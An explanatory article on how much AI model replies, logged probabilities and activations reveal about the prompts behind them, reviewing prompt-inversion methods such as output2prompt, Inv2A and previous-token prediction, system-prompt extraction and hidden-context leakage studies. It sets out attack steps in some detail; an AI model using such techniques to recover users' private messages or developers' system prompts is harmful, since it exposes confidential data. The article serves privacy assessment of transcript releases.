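# How much AI model responses reveal about the prompts behind them

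## Why a reply carries information about its prompt

A large language model writes a reply by continuing the text it has received, which is called the prompt. Because the reply depends on the prompt, anyone who reads the reply can learn something about the prompt, and sometimes about the person who wrote it. This matters to companies, researchers and public bodies that want to publish or share their records of conversations with AI systems, or open them to auditors. An obvious precaution is to delete the users' messages and keep only the model's replies. How well this protects users depends on how much a reader can infer about the prompts from the replies.

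### One exchange with the question removed

Suppose a supermarket offers a recipe assistant with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. The instructions are to suggest quick dinners and recommend the shop's own products. A user writes, "I'm 11 weeks pregnant and feel sick. What can I cook tonight?" The model answers that ginger and rice soup is gentle on the stomach and takes 20 minutes, and adds, "Use our own-brand stock, cook the egg until the yolk is firm, and finish with pasteurised cheese."

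The prompt is the system prompt together with the user's message. The context is the prompt plus everything else the model can read when it replies, which in larger products includes earlier turns, stored memories about the user, documents and the results of tools such as a search engine. The transcript is the record of the exchange. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software, the transcript also includes its actions and the tool results.

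A response-only release would omit the user's message and keep the reply. A reader could still tell that somebody wanted a quick dinner and had an unsettled stomach. The firm yolk and pasteurised cheese suggest a person who must avoid food-borne infection, which could be explained by pregnancy or chemotherapy. The words "our own-brand" reveal part of the system prompt. The reader could not recover the eleven weeks, the phrasing of the question, or whether the user was asking for herself or for someone else.

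### The reply as one draw from a distribution

A model has no stored answer to look up. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), taking into account the whole context and the reply so far. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, write the probability of a reply y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

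P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prompt x appears in every factor, so it can affect more than the reply's topic. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, style and patterns of token choice among the properties of a response that can vary with a secret in the context, even when the response never mentions it.

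In theory, almost any change to a prompt changes the model's computation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, in the standard type of language model, two different prompts lead to different internal states with probability one over the model's random starting parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result to the output probabilities. Both proofs treat the parameters as real numbers of unlimited precision, which computers only approximate, and the differences can be minute. The larger obstacle is that someone reading a transcript sees only one reply sampled from the output probabilities, and two different sets of probabilities can easily produce the same reply.

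Jokes show this well. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short joke. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same stock joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and nobody who reads that joke can say which of the eleven was in the prompt. The other four words brought a joke about a library, which the model also told when it held no secret at all. (If that split were stable, a reader who knew about it could still narrow fifteen words to four.)

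Longer replies fit fewer possible prompts but seldom just one, so an attacker is usually left with several candidates, some more likely than others. Suhail and colleagues trained a model to infer prompts from replies and sampled it repeatedly on a single reply about competitors' pricing. They published seven candidate prompts. One matched the original word for word, and another was close to a paraphrase of it. Others differed more, including one that asked for a list of pricing strategies and one that asked how to identify the marketing strategies that best attract clients.

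### From a cue to a probability

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a cue in a reply and a condition that the user may have, it reads:

P(condition | cue) = P(cue | condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(cue)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a service's users have a condition, and that some cue, such as advice to choose pasteurised cheese, appears in 40% of replies to them and in 2% of replies to everyone else. Among 10,000 users, 200 have the condition, and 80 of those receive a reply with the cue. Of the other 9,800 users, 196 receive one too. In total, 276 users receive the cue, and 80 of them have the condition. Finding the cue in a reply therefore raises the probability that the user has the condition from 2% to about 29%, so a reader who concluded that the user had it would still be wrong more often than right.

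A second cue of equal strength raises the probability to about 89%, because it appears for 32 of the 80 and for about 4 of the 196. This assumes that the cues are independent, meaning that seeing the first does not make the second more likely, either among people with the condition or among people without it. Two phrases that always occur together count as one cue, so the probability stays at 29%. Cues from separate replies combine in the same way, and the attack that Fairoze and colleagues formalise multiplies the likelihoods of all the replies it has collected.

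The starting probability matters as much as the cue. If the same replies came from a service for expectant parents where half the users had the condition, one cue would raise the probability from 50% to about 95%. Describing where a set of transcripts came from gives readers a better starting probability.

### Four things a release can give away

The prompt's wording is one thing a reply can reveal. In the soup example, this is the sentence the user typed or the developer's instructions, which a company may regard as trade secrets. Prompt reconstruction methods are meant to recover this wording.

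A reply can reveal a fact from the context without revealing the exact wording. Examples include the own-brand instruction, a stored memory, or an account number that the model could read but had no reason to use.

A reader may infer an attribute of the user from a reply even when that attribute appears nowhere in the context. For example, if a user asks only which cheeses are safe, a reader may infer from the answer, rightly or wrongly, that the user is pregnant. Researchers call this attribute inference and have measured it on ordinary replies.

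Identifying the user, by name or by a known account, usually requires information from outside the transcript, such as a public profile that matches details in it.

These losses can occur separately, so a low score for one is no evidence about the other three. An attacker may recover "Translate this into French" exactly and learn nothing about anyone, while a poor paraphrase of a medical question can expose the diagnosis.

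### Measures and their baselines

Exact match is the share of prompts that an attack recovers word for word. Suppose an attacker reconstructs the user's message as "I'm 30 weeks pregnant and feel sick. What can I cook tonight?" and gets eleven of the twelve words right. The attempt still counts as a failure under exact match.

Measures of token overlap give partial credit. Token F1 combines precision, the share of reconstructed words that occur in the original, with recall, the share of original words that the attack recovered. It ignores word order, and here it is 92%. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching runs of consecutive words, so it also rewards correct order. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) uses F1 to measure keyword recovery and BLEU to measure local fluency. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) prefers F1, arguing that order typically matters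 less than meaning in a reconstruction. Both measures treat all words alike, which is a serious fault when the subject is privacy. The guess "Pregnant, 11 weeks, nauseous: dinner ideas?" exposes everything sensitive in the message but has an F1 of only 33%. For a test on company emails, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* therefore adds a separate score, based on a language model's judgment of whether the reconstruction reveals confidential content.

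Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Paraphrases score well, but so do bad guesses. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guess prompts from another model's most likely next words. None of the guesses matched a prompt exactly, yet they scored between 75 and 79 on a scale of 100. A purpose-built model that worked from the text of replies scored 90, also with no exact matches. That 90 is much less impressive than it sounds, because weak guesses already score 75 or more.

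Embedding similarity fails most plainly on names and numbers. *What is in a name?* (2025) replaced the names of people in texts about books and compared the versions. The average cosine ran from about 0.75 to 0.91 depending on the embedding model, so scores from different models are not comparable. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) traces similar errors to spelling. The two models it examines most closely put 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. A reconstruction can thus score highly if it has the right topic and sentence structure but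 the wrong person and the wrong dose. Morris and colleagues give an example in which a question about John Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as one about J. D. Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suhail and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, which scored higher on cosine similarity (89 against 86) but much lower on exact match (25 against 65). These figures should be treated with caution because the reported average F1 is lower than the exact-match rate for both methods. An exact match has a token F1 of 100%, so this is impossible unless at least one of the two measures departs from its usual definition.

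An attack that answers a yes-or-no question about people can be measured by its true-positive rate, the share of people with the property whom it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of people without the property whom it flags wrongly. In the Bayes example, these are 40% and 2%. The difference, 38 points, is the attack's advantage, which is zero for blind guessing. An attack with a large advantage can still give weak evidence about any one person. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether an attack could tell that a particular memory was in a model's context. It had a true-positive rate of 64% and an advantage of 32 points, which implies a false-positive rate of about 32%. When the false-positive rate was held to 2.4%, the attack found only 14% of the memories. For a fact as rare as the 2% condition, a flag raises the probability to about 4% at the higher false-positive rate and about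 11% at the lower one. Someone deciding on a release should therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a low, stated false-positive rate.

A guesser that scores below chance also shows that replies leak information about their prompts. Holtzman and West also asked for stories and had a second model pick which of two stories belonged to a given secret word. When they told GPT-5.4 to avoid every association with its word, the guesser was right 8.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so an attacker who reversed each answer would have been right 91% of the time.

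Remaining entropy measures a reader's uncertainty about a secret in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a random two-digit secret, which has 100 equally likely values, it starts at log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and falls to zero when the reader knows the secret for certain. This measure captures partial progress that exact match misses, but it can also understate an attack. Fairoze and colleagues report that their best attack on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every two-digit secret in the test, although the lowest remaining entropy was 2.06 bits. This happens when an attack ranks the right digit first every time but gives it only about half of the probability. For Grok 4, the remaining entropy was 5.21 bits, which looks close to harmless, but the best attack still identified 94.5% of the digits.

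Each of these numbers needs to be compared with what an attacker could achieve without the reply. A blind guess finds a two-digit secret 1% of the time. If a fifth of prompts to a service were the same greeting, an attacker who always guessed it would score 20% on exact match. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, recommends reporting the improvement over such a baseline, and warns that a low average error may hide the exact recovery of one especially sensitive item.

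### What editing cannot add, and what combining can

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly a model ties responses to prompts. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, an edited reply cannot carry more information about the prompt than the original did unless the editor consulted the prompt or something else that depends on it. This applies to translation, summary and random deletion.

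The theorem sets an upper limit on how much an edited reply can reveal about its prompt, and an edit may leave the reply at that limit. For example, changing "pasteurised cheese" to "cheese made from pasteurised milk" removes nothing that the reader needs. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort needed to extract the information. A translation can make a reply readable to an attacker who could not read it before.

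The condition about not consulting the prompt is easy to break. If an editor checks each user's message and cuts food-safety advice only from replies to pregnant users, recipes with eggs and soft cheese but no safety advice become a new cue that the user is pregnant. Holtzman and West saw something similar when the writer knew the secret. When told to avoid anything associated with "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety.

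A second reply to the same prompt, or to the same user, adds new evidence. If two candidate prompts are very alike, a single reply might favour the true one by only 0.01 bits on average, which is far too little to notice. Over 1,000 independent replies, the expected evidence adds up to 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Hu and colleagues generalise this argument by scoring each possible system prompt on how badly it predicts the replies. With enough replies, the true prompt has the lowest score, and under the assumptions of the proof no other prompt ties with it.

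In one experiment, a system prompt told a small open model that it loved a certain animal, and the model then produced 10,000 continuations of number sequences. The researchers' search method, which had access to the model's weights, returned a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven of the eight other search methods they tried never named it. Their method recovered only the rough wording. For example, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" became a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

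## Reconstructing the prompt from the reply

The search that identified the animal prompts needed the model's weights and 10,000 outputs. Someone reading a response-only release usually has one reply to each user message and no special access to the model. Methods for prompt reconstruction, which papers call language model inversion, have come closer to working under those conditions. The method from 2023 needed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one from July 2026 needs a single reply. Headline scores rose over the same period, but they come from different target models and prompts, and one important result defines "exact" differently.

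### From probabilities to a handful of replies

Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities that Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, assigns to each possible next token after a prompt. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt yields 32,000 probabilities. The researchers split these into 42 blocks, converted each block into a vector and trained T5, a small model that turns one text into another, to write out the prompt from the vectors. After training on about 2.3 million prompts, T5 recovered 23% of unseen prompts word for word from the chat version of Llama 2. A T5 model trained to use the text of one reply per prompt instead recovered none word for word.

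Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, replaced the probabilities with 64 replies to the same prompt. They conjectured that the small differences between such replies hold useful information. Their method, output2prompt, encodes each reply separately, and T5 then generates the prompt from all 64 encodings. It needed only 30,000 training prompts and four hours on one graphics processor, and it recovered 21% of short prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat. Using 256 replies instead of 64 raised BLEU, the word-sequence score, only slightly, from 56.8 to 57.7.

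Those replies were unusually varied because the researchers had raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. At a more ordinary temperature, BLEU fell from 57 to 45. Releases rarely contain 64 replies to the same user message, but they do contain thousands produced under the same system prompt, so this research is more relevant to developers' instructions than to users' questions.

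In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to guess the prompt, without training a model. Given one reply about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 produced a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were in the reply but not in the original prompt. When given five replies, it left out these details and recovered more of those in the original prompt.

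The full method generates five candidate prompts, runs each through the target model and counts the words that the new reply shares with each of the five original replies. A candidate's score is the average of its mean overlap and its best overlap. GPT-3.5 then describes how the new replies differ from the originals and revises the candidates. The method repeats this cycle five times. Li and Klabjan judged the results by embedding similarity, which was 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with another on the same test. They report higher similarity than output2prompt, but embedding similarity cannot show whether the method recovers a prompt's exact wording.

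### One reply, with the model's weights

A target model has already learned which replies follow which prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, use that knowledge by having the target reconstruct the prompt. Feeding a reply directly back into the model gives poor results (a BLEU score below 5 in their test with GPT-2, a much older model). Their method, Inv2A, therefore adds a trained encoder that converts the reply into vectors the unchanged target can take as input.

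Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt, so that chance differences in wording matter less. In the second, it learns to produce vectors from which the target writes the correct prompt.

Given one reply from Llama 2 Chat, Inv2A recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight collections. Output2prompt, also restricted to one reply, recovered 4.0%, and GPT-4o, with only four worked examples in its instructions, recovered 4.3%. But Inv2A requires the attacker to have the target model's weights. The setting was also favourable, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the target on 50,000 examples from each collection so that its replies would follow the prompts closely.

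### Previous-token prediction, step by step

Suhail and colleagues reconstruct a prompt from a single reply, without access to the model's weights. Their method, previous-token prediction (PTP), trains an inverse model to predict each token from the tokens that follow it. The inverse model can then start at the end of a reply and work backward to the prompt.

The attacker first generates text from the target, without using any real prompts. The attacker gives the target each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, and the target continues from that token up to a length of 256 tokens. One pass yields about 38 million tokens and takes around an hour on a single data-centre processor. The attacker generates fresh text for every pass, which gives the inverse model more variety to learn from.

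Next, the attacker reverses the order of the tokens in each text. If each word and punctuation mark is a token, "Which cheeses are safe? Hard cheeses are." becomes ". are cheeses Hard ? safe are cheeses Which". A model that processes this from left to right gets the answer before the question, both in reverse word order.

The attacker then trains a new model from scratch on the reversed text. The model learns to predict the next token as usual, but here that token is the previous one in the original text.

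The fourth step trains the inverse model on real prompts. Suhail and colleagues took 400 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and had the target model answer each one. They joined each prompt to its reply, reversed the sequence, and briefly trained the inverse model on the result. This mostly teaches it the format of real prompts. Training on the 400 pairs alone, without the synthetic text, failed.

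To attack a new reply, the attacker reverses it, gives it to the inverse model and lets the model continue. The continuation is the prompt in reverse. For a prompt x of n tokens and a reply y, the inverse model computes

P(x | y) = P(xₙ | y) × P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, y) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ, y)

This mirrors the formula the target model uses to generate a reply. Choosing the most likely token at each step gives one reconstruction of the prompt, while sampling gives several, such as the seven candidates for the question about competitors' pricing.

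PTP uses only one reply during an attack, but preparing it takes a great many queries to the target model. Word-for-word recovery also requires the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A reader who has only a published file and cannot query the model behind it would have to train on another model and hope that the result transfers.

### What a score of 64.8 means

Suhail and colleagues tested PTP on 100 other ShareGPT prompts, with replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. PTP's exact score was 64.8, against 25.4 for the best of three output2prompt variants and 0.6 for reverse prompt engineering. Output2prompt scored higher than PTP on embedding similarity, however.

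PTP's exact-match score of 64.8 is most probably an average of partial scores, perhaps the proportion of tokens in the right place. The paper's appendix defines exact match as the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, but the reported results do not fit that definition. The score is higher than the average token F1, and it is not a whole number, as a percentage of 100 prompts would be unless the researchers averaged several runs. The appendix also describes the scores as a large group near 1 with a tail of lower values, whereas a word-for-word measure could give each prompt only 0 or 1.

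Another reason for suspicion is that output2prompt scores 25.4 here, but when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ShareGPT prompts, it produced almost no exact matches, even after fine-tuning. Shorter prompts and a different target may account for some of the gap.

PTP's result is still strong. The paper gives a margin of ±4.5 for the exact score. If this is the standard error over 100 prompts, it is close to the 4.8 expected if every prompt scored either 0 or 1, so most scores must lie near 0 or 1. In that case, between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the prompts must have scored above 0.9, and PTP recovered roughly half of the prompts verbatim or nearly so, from one reply each.

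The conditions were easy, however. The fine-tuning prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, or a sentence or two, and the main target model has 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Small models also tend to repeat the question. Qwen's reply to "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" opens with "Reach out to competitors to gain insights into their pricing strategies", so the inverse model could copy much of the prompt from the reply. On replies from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the exact score fell to 17 and token F1 to 12. Embedding similarity fell only from 86 to 84, so that measure alone would not show how much the reconstructions had worsened.

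The table sets out the main results on users' prompts. The percentages come from different test sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What the attacker uses | Replies per prompt | Target | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All next-token probabilities | None | Llama 2 7B Chat | 23% |
| Output2prompt, Zhang and colleagues | 30,000 training prompts with replies | 64 | Llama 2 7B Chat | 21% |
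| Reverse prompt engineering, Li and Klabjan | A general model and queries to the target | 5 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6, probably an averaged score |
| Inv2A, Ye and colleagues | The target's weights and 15,000 training prompts per collection | 1 | Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned | 10% |
| PTP, Suhail and colleagues | Many queries to the target, its tokenizer and 400 prompts | 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | 64.8, probably an averaged score |

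### Longer prompts and system prompts

Exact recovery becomes much harder as prompts get longer. An attack that gets each token right 98.5% of the time, independently of the others, would recover about 65% of 28-token prompts without an error, 5% of 200-token prompts and 0.2% of 400-token prompts. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but measured rates of exact recovery also fall with length.

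Ye and colleagues tried Inv2A on system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real chatbots, giving the attack eight replies for each prompt. It recovered two of the 500 prompts exactly (0.4%), with a token F1 of 53%. Output2prompt recovered none in the same test. Inv2A's BLEU score also fell as user prompts got longer, and very few of those prompts reached even 120 words.

To test the effect of prompt length, Zhang and colleagues ran output2prompt, which had been trained on system prompts of around 200 tokens, on groups of prompts with average lengths from 108 to 433 tokens. The reconstructions averaged between 173 and 204 tokens in every group, so the method was padding short prompts and condensing long ones. Token F1 was 75% for prompts near the training length and 62% for the longest group. Cosine similarity stayed above 97 in every group.

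The method probably scores higher on synthetic system prompts than it would on real ones, since one model wrote all the synthetic prompts to the same specification. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised chatbots, token F1 was only 38%. Even so, when the researchers showed GPT-4o each original prompt and its reconstruction, it rated about two-thirds of the pairs as likely to produce similar outputs. That may be enough for a competitor who wants to copy a chatbot.

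The queries in this experiment were also more revealing than ordinary conversation, because the researchers asked each chatbot to describe itself, suggest questions and list situations in which it would be useful. A published set of transcripts will contain far more than 64 replies, but most will be about everyday tasks such as recipes or invoices. Some instructions may leave no trace. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a history tutor, but to become a futurist if the user types "CHANGE". Unless someone in the transcripts typed that word, the replies would contain no sign of the futurist instruction.

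An attacker who can talk to a live product can get its system prompt more easily by questioning it than by reconstructing the prompt from replies. *Just Ask* (2026) reports obtaining system prompts this way from all 41 models it tested, including closed frontier models. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) finds that this kind of extraction also works less well when prompts are longer and more structured, or when the attacker sees only part of the output. Publishing replies from a product that anyone can use may therefore expose little more of its system prompt. This does not apply to an internal tool if outsiders can see only its replies.

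There is less evidence on long user messages. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Dong, Meng and colleagues tested output2prompt on a 384-token message in which a pregnant woman described a dispute with her former partner over collecting the children. output2prompt returned one sentence about managing tension. This is a single example, and the version they used was trained on much shorter prompts, so it shows where that method fails but not what a method built for long messages could do.

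### Names, numbers and invented details

For privacy, a few words in a prompt usually matter more than the rest, and none of the five methods' main scores measures them separately. Researchers have also lacked suitable test material, because publishing real prompts full of personal details would itself breach privacy. Thornton, Pritom and Gupta (2026), in *PANOPTICON*, offer a synthetic substitute with 67,718 prompts based on invented people. About 57,000 of the prompts contain personal details such as an employer or a blood type. They call it the first benchmark for inversion on private text, but in their own case study they attack a model's internal activations, not its replies. How often an attack on ordinary replies recovers a name or a number is still unknown.

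The published examples do suggest a pattern. In one from Suhail and colleagues, a user asked for an advertising campaign on Pinterest for the brand Semilac, and both the reply and the reconstruction named Pinterest and Semilac. In another, from Zhang and colleagues, the reconstruction of a question about IBM's purchase of Venetica included both company names, even when the replies came from GPT-3.5 and the attack had been trained on Llama 2. Morris and colleagues, who had only the next-token probabilities, reconstructed the name in a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship less accurately, as the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program".

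Ye and colleagues measured Inv2A's attention to see which parts of a reply it uses. Words that occur in both the prompt and the reply received 1.70 times the average attention, up from 1.46 times without the trained encoder. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on, but this result fits the examples, in which rare details mostly survive when the reply repeats them. A reader can find those details in the published text without an attack. When the reply leaves a detail out, there may be no way to recover it. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" both give the answer "2".

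When reconstruction methods lack information, they usually fill the gap with something plausible, which looks the same as a correct recovery. Zhang and colleagues' method, used to reconstruct a question about two ways of cleaning a pan from GPT-3.5's replies, got the first way right but changed the second from scrubbing immediately with a dry towel to scrubbing with one for a few hours. In a medical question, the same kind of error could link someone to the wrong drug or illness. Running the reconstructed prompt through the target model and comparing the replies is only a partial check, because prompts with different details can produce similar answers.

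### Larger and newer models

Most of these figures come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Exact recovery fell sharply in the few tests on models whose replies were not used in training. After training on replies from Llama 2 Chat, output2prompt recovered 21% of prompts exactly from that model, 9% from GPT-3.5, 7% from Mistral 7B and 6% from Gemma 2B. PTP's exact recovery also dropped substantially when Suhail and colleagues gave it replies from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered the question about finding out competitors' prices with a warning about competition law, PTP reconstructed a request for pricing trends and ways to increase market share, which kept the topic but lost what the user wanted to do.

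These tests all apply an attack built for one model to the replies of another. An attacker who prepared specifically for a large model might do better, but would need many more queries. No one has published results of that kind for the methods described here on a current frontier model.

Attackers have better tools as well. In Ye and colleagues' test on user prompts, GPT-4o with four examples did about as well as output2prompt, which was trained on 15,000 prompts per collection. On conversations unlike the training data, GPT-4o recovered between 1% and 6% of prompts exactly across four targets, about the same as Inv2A. An attacker today can use a far more capable general model than GPT-4o without special preparation, so a low score for a 2024 attack is weak evidence that a 2026 release is safe.

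### Why probabilities and activations reveal more

Some logs contain more than text. A developer may store the probabilities behind each token, or an auditor may ask for the model's internal activations to run safety checks. Both give an attacker much more information about the prompt than the reply does.

A single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 15 bits of information. The model samples that token from a list of 32,000 probabilities, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 512,000 bits. A substantial part of that capacity, though not all, holds information about the prompt. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the probabilities before and after. Small differences remained even far from the changed word, mostly among very unlikely tokens. Sampling almost never picks those tokens, so a reader of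 the text would not see the differences.

Reconstruction was poor until the researchers supplied nearly the whole distribution, which suggests that a log with only the five most likely tokens at one position is much safer than a complete one. Truncation is less reassuring when the log covers every position in a long reply. Suhail and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Nazir and others that combines probabilities from successive steps and recovers considerably more prompts exactly.

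However, probabilities are harder to learn from than text. When Ye and colleagues trained the 2023 method on 15,000 prompts per collection instead of 2.3 million, it recovered almost no prompts exactly.

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from the prompt to those probabilities. Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A 4,112-token prompt therefore produces almost 17 million numbers at each layer, in token order. An attacker who has these numbers has a vector for every token of the prompt, and so does not need to infer the prompt from the reply.

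Dong and colleagues exploited this using a copy of the model's weights. Their attack starts with a placeholder for each token in the prompt, runs the placeholders through the first half of the model and measures how far the resulting activations are from the leaked ones. It then adjusts the placeholders to reduce the difference and repeats the process thousands of times. Finally, it replaces each placeholder with the vocabulary token it most resembles.

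The attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 with a token F1 of 87%. On the 25 longest prompts in each of four medical and coding collections, average F1 under the best settings ranged from 92% to 98%, though the attack recovered none of these prompts perfectly from Llama 3. Typical errors were a near-synonym, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", or a stray fragment of another script, and the story in the researchers' 384-token example is still easy to follow despite them. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, the attack recovered at least half of the long coding prompts without error under its better setting.

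Keeping the weights secret makes this harder but does not prevent it. Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate activations into text, using about 9,500 general prompts and the activations the target model produced for them. It reached an F1 of 91% on long messages about mental health sent to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but only about 60% on coding prompts, because they were unlike its training data.

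The prompt's wording may also remain recoverable from later layers. Dong and colleagues' attack weakened at the last layer of Llama 2, where it recovered only 4% of short prompts exactly, but that was a limit of their search. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts lead to different internal states and turned the proof into an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers the exact input from activations in time proportional to the input's length. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) conclude from experiments on GPT-2 that last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text.

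This matters for audits because researchers use activations to detect factual errors and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Dong and colleagues name an outside safety auditor as one possible attacker. A company that shares activations but withholds its users' messages has, for most purposes, disclosed those messages anyway. If the auditor needs only a detector's verdict on each reply, the company can run the detector itself and share the scores, which contain far less information about what the user wrote.

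## Detecting hidden context that the reply never mentions

Reconstruction mostly recovered details that the reply repeated. Other attacks look for facts that the reply leaves out, such as a stored memory or a confidential code in the system prompt. The attacker only has to answer a narrow question about the context, such as whether it contained a certain memory, rather than rebuild the prompt. These attacks have recovered short secrets from commercial models with near-perfect accuracy, but under conditions that a reader of a published file would seldom have.

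### How an unmentioned fact shapes a reply

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and the model continued with "eucalyptus leaves". Liking koalas has no bearing on what a man eats, but koalas and eucalyptus are closely associated in the text that models learn from. The researchers called this effect semantic leakage and tested 13 models for it with 109 such prompts. They compared each completion with one that the same model wrote when the prompt left out the irrelevant concept. If the concept had no influence, the completion written with it would be the closer of the two to that concept in meaning half the time. It was closer in 61% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

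The effect persists when the prompt links the concept to a different person from the one the model is asked about. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small, on prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models' answers still leaned towards the concept, and four models' answers leaned further than when the prompt was about one person throughout. A trace in a reply is therefore evidence that a subject came up in the context, but not of whom it concerned. If a user mentions her pregnant sister and then asks for a dinner recipe for herself, the recipe may still show signs of the pregnancy, and a reader could easily conclude that the user is pregnant.

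A fact in the hidden context can also make a reply leave something out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked assistants everyday questions that called for a warning and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. Storing the single line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's replies that lacked at least one critical item from 16% to 64%. For the other four models, the share rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

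Cahyono studied harm to users and did not try to infer the memory from the reply, but the figures show how this could be done. A reply is four times as likely to have a missing item when the preference is stored as when it isn't. If one user in ten has the preference stored, seeing a reply with a missing item raises the probability that this user does from 10% to about 31%. But it is difficult to recognise that an item is missing without the user's question. A more sensitive memory, that the user gets anxious about health or money, raised the same model's rate of missing items by only 10 percentage points.

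An instruction to avoid a subject also puts that subject in the context. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told small open models not to mention a concept, then trained simple classifiers to detect it in the models' internal states. Unsurprisingly, the classifiers detected the concept more strongly than when the prompt had never raised it, even though the models avoided the word. More importantly for a reader, the banned concept also measurably influenced the text.

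### Secret words in short stories

Holtzman and West tested whether another model could detect such an influence. They gave each writer model one of 15 secret words, such as "lighthouse", "patience" or "invoice", told it to keep the word completely hidden, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. A guesser model then picked which of two stories went with a given word (chance is 50%). Some guessers strongly favoured whichever story came first, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

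In another version, they told the writer to pick a completely unrelated subject and avoid any theme, image or word that could be linked to the secret. The table shows the guesser's accuracy under both instructions.

| Writer model | Told to keep the word hidden | Told to avoid every association |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
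| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but its theme often did. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

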